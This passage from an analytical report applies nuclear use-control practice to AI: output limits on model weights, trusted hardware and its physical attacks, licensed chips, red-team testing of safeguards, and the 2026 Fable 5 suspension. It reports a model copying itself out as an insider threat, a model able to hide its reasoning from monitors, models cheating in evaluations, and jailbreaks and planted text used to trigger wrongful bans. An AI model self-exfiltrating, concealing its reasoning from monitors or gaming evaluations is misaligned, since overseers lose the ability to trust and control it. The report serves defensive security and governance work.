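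But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a model still works fairly well with 4 bits stored for each weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the terabyte shrinks to 250 gigabytes (a gigabyte is a billion bytes), which takes 2.9 days to copy at 1 megabyte a second. If a quarter of the smaller file is enough to be dangerous, the time falls to about 17 hours. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

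Limits on individual users aren't enough either. RAND suggests that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights might each get a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte file of weights. But RAND would allow perhaps 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could copy the whole file in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two. A limit on the total output of all accounts therefore matters more than each person's quota.

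At SL4, the total limit covers every connection. It is built into the hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster, so hackers who take over the software can't raise it. The limit also works against a model that tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat.

RAND suggests limiting the data sent out each year to at most 5% of the weights' size. For a terabyte of weights, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second, enough for roughly 270 words of English. That may be enough for a small research team. A public service producing ten words a second for each of 10,000 users would need 100,000 words a second, hundreds of times the limit.

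This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different uses. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Programs that need a lot of data would run in the same isolated area as the weights, which the draft calls a weight enclave, and only short results would leave it.

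A popular hosted service needs looser limits on how much output can leave, so it has to rely more on restricting what kind. At SL3, a program serving the public can return the model's answers but has no function that returns the weights. This protects against direct copying of the weights, but not against distillation.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, and would ban wireless devices there. Larger transfers out would have to use encrypted physical media. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. They list this as an unsolved problem.

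Even perfect security for the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that employees can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. A rival with enough data and computing power could then use them to train its own model without stealing the weights.

### Approval before anyone moves the weights

Developers sometimes have good reasons to copy a model's weights, such as opening a new data centre. At SL3, each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the system records each one. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

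Security depends on the size of this group as well as the number of approvals required. Suppose any two members can approve a copy, and each member independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. In a group of 20, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 1.7%. In a group of 100, it is about 26%. A smaller group is safer, but also more likely to have nobody suitable available in an emergency.

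RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Restricted programs reduce the conflict by letting researchers work with the model without being able to read its weights.

The program that counts approvals has to be tamper-proof, like Anderson's reference monitor, so RAND requires two people to approve any change to security-critical code. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours to give other staff time to object. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval through software or by splitting a cryptographic key among the approvers, as in Shamir's scheme. At least one approver would have to hold the highest of the five clearances in their proposal.

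All this resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, with the same weakness if the two people cooperate.

### How a trusted execution environment works

Encrypted weights become vulnerable when an ordinary computer decrypts them to run the model. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only in a protected part of the processor. The general approach is called confidential computing.

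A developer could use one to release a model's key in five steps:

1. **Identify the chip.** The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. **Measure the code.** When the chip starts, it calculates a short number, called a hash, from the software it is about to run. Changing even one character of the software gives a completely different hash.
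3. **Prove the measurement.** The developer's key server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash and sends back the result. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old proof. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. **Release the key.** The server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that chip can read.
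5. **Decrypt inside.** The chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only its answers.

A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it, because his own computer can't produce the proof in the third step. To withdraw permission, the developer can have the server refuse to release the key the next time the chip starts. The server can also require approval from several people before it releases a key. This arrangement is similar to a PAL, where someone other than the weapon's operator holds the code.

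The method fails if the approved program can leak the weights. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. RAND would therefore allow only audited code that cannot output the weights or the key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might still leak data by combining individually allowed operations, and that current products cannot prevent this.

RAND also recommends a stricter version in which the chip generates the encryption key itself and never releases it, so no outside server holds a key that a hacker could steal. But if the chip breaks, nobody can decrypt that copy of the weights, so the developer needs other protected copies to keep the service running.

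Confidential computing is already available on commercial AI chips, but with important gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate trusted environment in the server's main processor to protect memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor can expose a model on the AI chip. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes this dependence by letting the AI chip control its own protected memory. Thiergart and colleagues caution that new hardware security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask chipmakers for them early.

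### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated trusted execution environments on widely used server processors. All three required physical access to the server but only cheap equipment.

| Attack | Main products affected | Approximate equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 |
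| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind. This matched their stated policy, but it means that customers shouldn't rely on these products for protection against a person who has the machine. RAND had already specified in 2024 that a trusted environment for weights should resist physical attack, and noted that the trusted environments on AI chips did not.

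The most serious result for use control is the theft of a processor's attestation key. A thief with that key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The developer's server would then send the decryption key to a machine where the thief can copy everything. TEE.fail showed that this weakness could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation partly depends on the main processor.

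These attacks matter more when the server is at a customer's site than when it is in the developer's own guarded data centre. The customer has physical access and as much time as he likes, and he needs to break into only one machine to get a working copy of the model. In the data centre, an attacker first has to get past the guards, and trusted hardware still helps against hackers who break in over the network. At present, trusted hardware is therefore useful as extra protection for weights the developer already guards, but it is a poor substitute for guarding them.

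### Chips that need a licence

Other proposals put the lock on the computing power instead of the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than files. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and only a few companies can do key steps in making them. Chips therefore have some of the scarcity that makes nuclear locks effective.

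One idea on their list is to enforce rules remotely through the hardware. For example, a chip could require a renewable licence, which is a signed message allowing that specific chip to perform a certain number of operations. The chip would have a unique identity and a counter that its owner can't reset. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new licence.

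Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence covers 10²¹ operations. The chip would need a new licence after a million seconds of continuous work, or about 11.6 days. If somebody stole the chip, the licensing authority could refuse to renew its licence, leaving the thief with at most 11.6 days of continuous use. A licence for fewer operations would stop the thief sooner, but it would also make honest owners more vulnerable to failures of the authority's computers.

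Like a PAL, this requires outside authorisation, but a licence lets the chip run any program until the allowance runs out. To distinguish a dangerous program from a harmless one, the chip would need much more information about what it was running.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have taken a simpler approach by requiring advanced chips under export control to have a way of verifying their location. A location check could reveal that a chip had been smuggled to another country, but it wouldn't stop the chip from working.

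### Several-party approval for large training runs

Sastry and colleagues also list a way to prevent risky training runs by giving several parties control over the computing power. For example, a developer might describe a planned run to a regulator and an independent safety organisation. If both approved, each would sign a digital permission for a particular group of chips and a maximum number of operations. The chips would check the signatures before starting and stop when they reached the maximum.

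If each party signs separately, no single computer ever holds the complete power to approve, as one would if the holders of a split key rebuilt it. The developer also couldn't start a large run alone.

It is difficult to decide which runs need approval. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer could split the work into ten runs of 10²⁵ and claim they are unrelated. The chips would need a reliable record of earlier work to detect that one run continues another. More efficient training methods could also produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues mention algorithmic progress and small specialised models as limits on controlling AI through computing power.

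Requiring joint approval for training helps prevent people from creating a dangerous model without permission. It does little to stop them from using a model that already exists. A thief who steals the finished weights doesn't need to train the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would let chips enforce different rules as circumstances change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure. The processor could prove facts about what the chip had done, such as whether a training run followed agreed safety rules. In some versions, it could also block work that broke the rules. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable itself.

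A chip that disables itself when someone tampers with it is the closest equivalent to active protection in a nuclear weapon. Experimenting with ways around the lock would be expensive, since a mistake could ruin a valuable chip. But this protects only the chip, not any unencrypted copy of the weights.

Aarne and Petrie mainly want to help countries that distrust one another verify an agreement on AI. Each country would worry that another had hidden a backdoor in the design. They suggest developing the most important parts together and publishing the reasons for each design choice. Alternatively, rival groups of countries could each build a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This would make a backdoor less useful, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

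They also suggest that inspectors examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If a factory had secretly altered n devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Inspections would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single altered device. They could therefore discourage a country from building a secret data centre with thousands of altered chips. But they would rarely catch a thief using one altered device to extract a model, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one may be enough.

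Some of the parts exist, including open-source designs for security chips and commercial methods of resisting tampering, but the complete system was still a proposal in 2025. Aarne and Petrie think existing tamper protection may not be good enough for an international agreement, so engineers would probably have to develop something stronger.

### The hardware locks compared with a PAL

| Lock | Where the secret is | What tampering does | Who can withdraw permission | Stage |
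|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | a code held outside the weapon | may disable the weapon, depending on the design | whoever controls the code, before releasing it | in use |
| Trusted execution environment | a decryption key on the developer's server or inside the chip, and a signing key in the chip | may expose the keys on current products | the developer, if its server releases the key | on sale, with gaps |
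| Licensed chip | a signing key held by the licensing authority | depends on the design | the authority, when the current licence runs out | proposed in 2024 |
| Joint approval of training | a signing key held by each approver | depends on the design | the approvers, if the design lets them cancel a run | proposed in 2024 |
| Flexible guarantees | keys in the guarantee processor and with those who set the rules | disables the device | whoever the agreed rules authorise | proposed in 2025 |

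Only the trusted execution environment ties a particular model to particular hardware. The other mechanisms control computing power, so they limit how much someone can do with any model on the chips they cover. A developer could combine the two approaches by releasing a decryption key only to chips with a valid licence.

### Objections to locks on chips

A lock that can stop a chip remotely gives attackers a new target. If a hostile state stole the licensing authority's signing key, it could license its own smuggled chips. If it destroyed the authority's computers, it could shut down hospitals and power companies that used licensed chips. Nvidia has publicly opposed "kill switches", arguing that a deliberate weakness in a chip would eventually help hackers and hostile governments.

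Supporters can answer part of this objection with better design. Several organisations could share the signing power, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Chips could also keep working for a few weeks if they lost contact with the authority. But this grace period would also help a thief, and a flaw built into the hardware might be impossible to repair in chips already sold. The risk is easier to justify for a few large training centres than for every AI chip in ordinary use.

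The other danger is that a government or manufacturer could use a working lock to shut off a foreign competitor, a political opponent or an entire country. Aarne and Petrie recognise that one group of countries might exploit a flaw in the licence system to restrict another group's chips. They propose requiring several approvers to agree before the rules change, with a basic set of rules to fall back on. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural safeguards, and would exclude small-scale computing from these controls.

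These safeguards could prevent some abuse, but the owner of a locked chip still depends on other people's permission to use it. Countries that fear losing access would have a strong reason to develop their own chips without the lock. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of controlling computing power. If enough countries did so, the controls would mainly affect the countries that had accepted them.

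A more immediate limit is that new locks wouldn't cover chips already in use, whose owners could keep running stolen or published models. Aarne and Petrie propose registering large stocks of unlocked chips and watching for secret data centres. They accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, but argue that it could still govern the most powerful models, since these need the most chips.

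That argument is stronger for training than for misuse of an existing model. A terabyte of weights reduced to 250 gigabytes would fit in the memory of four H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and any register would probably miss some groups of four. An attack that needs millions of model runs would still be difficult with so few chips, but four might be enough for a criminal who needs help with a single dangerous project. As older chips fail and newer models need more memory, hardware locks would cover a larger share of useful computing power, though this would take years.

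## Testing both sides: misuse blocked, authorised use preserved

A developer could install every safeguard described so far and still not know whether they provide use control. The safeguards may fail to stop attackers, or they may block approved users. Someone who tests for only one of these failures could approve a useless control. The American nuclear weapons programme requires its staff to look for both.

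### What the Department of Energy reviews

The Department of Energy and its contractors must periodically review the risks of deliberate unauthorised use and of denial of authorised use. A review can cover a single weapon, a type of operation or a whole site, and the reviewers have to keep the results. The department also requires periodic checks against new threats and technology, because these can make an existing lock inadequate.

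At sites that handle complete nuclear explosives, reviewers evaluate the procedures, tools, test equipment and buildings as well as the locks. At sites that only make parts, they evaluate the designs and the production process, since a saboteur could weaken a lock before anyone installs it. Staff also inspect weapons in the stockpile to confirm that the use control devices still meet requirements and that nobody has altered them.

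Field offices use independent reviews to audit this work and record how each site dealt with the findings. Someone with enough authority has to settle any conflict between the parts of surety, and one senior official accepts the remaining risk for the weapons programme. Otherwise, each team could assume that another had accepted the risk.

The department wants use control features to work from as early as practicable in a weapon's assembly until as late as practicable in its dismantlement. For an AI model, this would mean restricting access as soon as the developer's own staff can use it, rather than waiting until public release.

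### A matching list for an AI service

An AI provider could turn these requirements into pairs of questions:

| Nuclear requirement | Question about misuse | Question about authorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Review both kinds of failure | How much effort does a prohibited use take? | How often does the service refuse approved work? |
| Reassess as threats change | Do the safeguards stop newly reported attacks? | Did the latest repair block honest users? |
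| Inspect the locks in service | Are the live safeguards the ones that testers attacked? | Do approved users get the access they were promised? |
| Plan for a damaged lock | What could an attacker do while a check is down? | What could an approved user still do? |
| Record conflicts | Who accepted the remaining risk of misuse? | Who accepted the remaining refusals and delays? |
| Audit independently | What did outside attackers achieve? | What did outside users experience? |

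The provider should set separate limits for missed attacks and wrongful refusals before testing, and report the two results separately. Suppose a new classifier raises the share of attacks blocked from 95% to 99%, but also raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 10%. A combined score could improve even though vetted users might find the service too unreliable for their work.

### Five steps for testing safeguards against misuse

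The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a procedure for testing whether safeguards block misuse. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop. Testers can check a requirement such as "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks", but "Users may not carry out cyber attacks" is a rule for users that a clause in the terms of service would satisfy.

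The developer then lists its safeguards. Some keep dangerous people from reaching the model, some stop people with access from getting harmful help, and others keep the first two kinds effective over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence, such as the results of attacks by hired testers, and plans regular retests. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence, because a developer has an interest in passing its own test.

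A provider could add a requirement for authorised use to the first step. For example, it might require that an approved hospital engineer get a useful answer to at least 99% of the requests her permission covers. Without such a requirement, a service that refused everyone would pass the whole procedure.

### From attackers' effort to an estimate of risk

Developers can present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low. Use control needs a control case, since approved users are supposed to have the dangerous capability.

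*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Experts write requests that a person would need answered to cause large-scale harm. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered and how long this takes.

Account bans need their own test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time attacking the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. In the main test, the developer tells testers each time the service would have banned them and adds that delay to their total time. If a tester would have been banned 15 times and each new account takes two days, the developer adds 30 days.

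The developer then estimates how much risk the model adds:

added risk = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the guarded model − chance without any model)

The two chances are averages over everyone who tries, and they depend on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose 50 people a year make a serious attempt, of whom 40 give up after a month and 10 continue for six months (all the figures here are invented):

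| | No model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after one month | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance of success after six months | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that every month of useful work with the model takes five more months of getting round its safeguards, so six months of effort achieves what one month would with an unguarded model. The guarded model adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 1.7 for an unguarded one. The developer multiplies the added successes by the expected harm per success and compares the result with a limit it set beforehand.

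Safeguards can also fail after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working, search for attacks that others have shared, and buy them if necessary. The developer promises to repair a weakness or restrict access within a month. That promise is good enough only if

time until risk passes the limit > time to detect + time to repair

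The same reasoning applies to a lock that delays a thief until the guards return. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that all the safeguards suddenly failed, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. A one-month response would leave two months to spare. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily, and a month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days. They left such fast attacks as an open problem, which is a serious gap for cybersecurity.

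The estimate also depends heavily on expert guesses. Nobody knows how many people attempt mass harm each year or how long they keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They considered only novices with less than $30,000. Estimating the risk from a professional criminal group would require a different red team and calculation.

One of their assumptions has weakened since 2025. They argued that a model would behave in use as it had in tests, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. A developer making a safety case for Astra would therefore need a new argument on this point, although this doesn't mean that Astra deceived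 its testers.

### Tests of deployed models in 2026

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips, or about 29 days on a thousand chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). People inside and outside the company also attacked the system, and OpenAI planned to continue the automated search after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's staff reproduce it, fix the weakness and test again.

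OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This may mean that the safeguards catch more attackers, refuse more defenders, or both, because "potentially harmful" activity includes some legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can cause trouble for honest users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

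The same document describes a way to forecast a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the prohibited answers. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the forecast rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. A provider could replay conversations in the same way to forecast wrongful refusals by a new classifier. The method is less suitable for forecasting deliberate misuse, because attackers change their requests when safeguards change.

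Test results can mislead even when the testers are careful. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In November it published a case study of how the choice of attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A provider should therefore publish both the success rate and how its testers chose their attacks.

Claude Fable 5 shows why the stated requirement matters. Before its release, Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after release, the government restricted the model, apparently over a much narrower jailbreak. The model had met Anthropic's requirement, but the government seems to have applied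 a stricter one that nobody had stated in advance.

### Measuring what approved users can do

A provider can measure how well it preserves authorised use by tracking wrongful refusals, approval times, outages and revocations. To measure wrongful refusals, it needs a set of requests known to be legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* is a good starting point because it lists the work that vetted defenders may do, including analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Working defenders should supply the test requests, since the classifier's designers may overlook requests that arise in real work.

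A small test can't show that refusals of legitimate requests are rare. If the true refusal rate is 1%, a test of 300 such requests would produce no refusals about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate matters for an agent, which may make many requests for one task. A task of 50 requests would finish without a refusal only about 60% of the time.

The provider should measure approval time from the application until the user can start working, and examine the slowest cases as closely as the average. Anthropic's decision times of two days and two weeks are only targets. Even if the average is close to them, some applicants could still wait months or never learn what went wrong, like the researcher whom OpenAI's system rejected after a successful identity check. The provider should also count how many revocations it later reversed and how long those users went without access.

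The evidence from vetted users is encouraging but incomplete. Project Glasswing's members used the model to find flaws, which shows that it was useful to them, but their findings don't show how many legitimate requests the service refused or what defenders missed because they were waiting for approval. OpenAI's test of its Daybreak tiers came closer to measuring authorised use, but it used requests from a test set rather than from customers' work.

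Attackers could also deny authorised use by provoking false alarms, much as a saboteur could disable a nuclear weapon by entering wrong codes. If a business bans an account after several alarms, an intruder could trigger them to lock out the account's owner. Text planted in a file or web page might also make the safeguards refuse the person whose agent reads it.

Developers already test for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in outside material to mislead a model. On OpenAI's test of search and similar tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. These tests measure whether planted text misleads the model. Developers could extend them to count how often it also causes an authorised user to be refused or banned. Whatever the result, a provider should not automatically ban a vetted account when the suspicious text came from somebody else.

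### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of authorised users losing a powerful AI model is the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | the US government restricted access, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| 26 June | the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
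| 30 June | the government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |

The suspension had two causes. First, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon had reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The technique let the model identify certain software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate one. Second, the government's order to block foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's employees. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

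The other cause was that Anthropic couldn't check nationalities, so Americans lost access too. The suspension was a government revocation for foreign users, but a loss of availability for American users, who were still authorised. This loss wasn't denial of authorised use in the nuclear sense, because no unauthorised person caused it.

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was back after 19. Bove (2026) rounded the period down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. An online service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for nearly nine hours a year, so a 19-day outage would use up about 52 years of that allowance. However, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who didn't need the strongest model could keep working.

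Anthropic argued that the suspension was disproportionate. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order kept little from attackers. However, officials could not have known immediately how much else the technique might unlock. A brief suspension while testers found out would have been reasonable, but the case for extending it weakens each week, particularly where it affects the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5.

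Access was restored more selectively than it had been suspended. The government first approved organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on that list beforehand, those organisations might not have lost access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A provider with such controls could practise cutting off one group of users and measure how many others lost access by mistake.

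Anthropic admitted that the new classifier in its repaired safeguard wrongly flagged more routine programming requests. American government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. BridgeMind, a group that runs programming tests, said Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned, because the service was passing too many tasks to a weaker model. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified those scores. Still, a repair that passes misuse tests could make the model much less useful to honest users.

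### When a check stops working

Every automatic check breaks down sometimes. A service fails open if it lets requests through while a check is down, and fails closed if it refuses them. If a classifier is down for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours, failing open gives attackers that long without screening, while failing closed locks out approved users for the same time.

Classifier outages may not happen at random. An attacker who can crash a classifier that fails open, letting requests through unchecked, will do so just before sending a prohibited request. If the classifier fails closed and blocks everything, a saboteur who can crash it might wait until a hospital needs help against a cyberattack. Testers should therefore establish who could cause an outage, as well as how often outages happen.

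A nuclear weapon with a permissive action link (PAL) fails closed, meaning it stays locked if the code can't arrive. British submarines fail open, in that their crews can launch without a code from outside. An AI provider can choose differently for each capability. Requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands should fail closed because nobody can reverse the harm, while requests to explain a common programming error can fail open.

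For the many requests between these extremes, the provider can offer a more limited service. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and a provider could do the same when a classifier breaks down. When a use control measure has degraded, the Department of Energy asks for "compensatory controls", which are other measures that make up for the loss. For an AI service, these might include a lower limit on requests, or a person who checks answers for the few customers whose work can't wait.

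### Emergency access with later review

A defender under attack may need a capability before anyone can review an application. If the hospital software company discovers at two in the morning that criminals are inside its booking system, waiting two days for a decision might make the access pointless. In such cases, the provider could give the defender access at once and review her use afterwards.

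Giving an engineer emergency access is much safer if the provider has already checked the company's identity and account security, so that the emergency changes only what the engineer may do. The grant could cover the company's own systems, last four hours and alert a second person at the company. The provider would keep full records, review them the next day and be able to end the access at any moment.

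Later review mainly deters people who expect to be identified. An employee is less likely to invent an emergency if her manager will read the records in the morning. Later review doesn't deter a thief using her credentials, and it can't undo harm. It is therefore a reasonable safeguard when someone asks for help examining their company's own software, but a poor one when they ask for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic.

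### How many people should have to approve?

Another way to handle emergencies is to have several people on call who can grant access quickly. Suppose there are five approvers, each reachable 95% of the time and each with a 5% chance of having been compromised, for instance through bribery or a stolen password. If they are independent, the chance that at least *k* of the five are reachable is

P(at least k) = sum, for i from k to 5, of C(5, i) × 0.95ⁱ × 0.05⁵⁻ⁱ

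where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five. Exchanging 0.95 and 0.05 gives the chance that at least *k* are compromised.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that compromised approvers can grant access |
|---|---|---|
| one | 99.99997% | 22.6% |
| two | 99.997% | 2.3% |
| three | 99.88% | 0.12% |
| four | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| five | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

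Requiring only one of the five approvals makes access almost always available, but there is more than a one-in-five chance that somebody can grant it improperly. Requiring all five nearly eliminates that risk but would leave more than a fifth of emergencies unanswered. Three is a good compromise if the two kinds of failure are about equally harmful. If one unauthorised approval could be catastrophic, four may be better, even though one emergency in 44 would then go unanswered.

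The middle column is slightly optimistic because it counts compromised approvers as helpful whenever they are reachable, though they might refuse a genuine request. If they always refused, each approver would be reachable and honest only 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and the chance of getting three approvals would fall from 99.88% to 99.2%. The provider should therefore test whether a few approvers could deny access as well as whether they could grant it.

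The calculation also depends on the approvers being independent. Suppose all five give their approval through the same program, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it and can forge their decisions. The chance of an unauthorised approval when three are required becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 1.1%

That is nearly ten times the figure in the table. Requiring all five approvals hardly helps, because the risk stays at about 1% instead of falling to 0.00003%. The multiplication behind the table is valid only if compromising one approver doesn't make it easier to compromise the next, but a single flaw in shared software compromises them all at once. The shared software could also fail for everyone at the same time. If it were down 1% of the time, the chance of getting three approvals would fall to about 98.9%.

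The approvers would be more independent if they had separate devices, software and managers. Replacing these people with five copies of one AI model would make the approvals less independent, because a request worded to deceive one copy would probably deceive all five. A provider can test for this kind of weakness by giving its testers control of one shared component and counting how many approvals the testers can then produce.

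### How much to publish

A full report of such tests would help attackers as well as customers. The US nuclear programme deals with this by keeping weaknesses strictly secret. In the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), the category Sigma 14 covers information about how someone could use an American weapon without authority or deny its use to others, and Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use control systems.

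To see this material, people need a security clearance, formal authorisation based on their duties, and a specific reason to know each piece of information. Staff must keep as few copies as the work allows, and anyone who removes the sensitive parts from a document must record the change. The rules are public, so outsiders can judge how the US Department of Energy protects the information without seeing it.

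An AI developer could copy part of this arrangement. It should treat methods of provoking false alarms as sensitive, just as Sigma 14 includes ways of denying authorised use. But complete secrecy is less effective for a hosted service, where anyone with an account can experiment, than for a weapon that few people touch. If one researcher finds a weakness, others may soon find it too. Customers and governments also can't choose sensibly between competing services if each developer merely asserts that its tests went well.

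Too much secrecy can also slow repairs. According to Anthropic, the government's letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work from its own understanding of the problem. The people who repair a safeguard need the full report immediately, even if some of it is withheld from the public.

Software companies usually ask researchers to report a flaw privately and publish it only after it has been fixed. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how well such practices would work for AI safeguards. Anthropic began offering rewards for reports of jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. For the test results as a whole, UK AISI suggests that developers show their full justification to relevant outsiders and publish a version that may omit some parts.

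A sensible public version of the test results would report how much effort testers needed to get past the safeguards, how long each weakness took to repair, the rate of wrongful refusals, approval times and outages. These figures let people compare services and reveal little about how to attack them. Independent auditors would also see the methods and the attacks that succeeded. For a hosted model, publishing a method is usually safe once the provider has repaired the weakness, because the repair applies to everyone who uses the model. With published weights, old copies keep the weakness permanently, so there may never be a safe time to publish the method.
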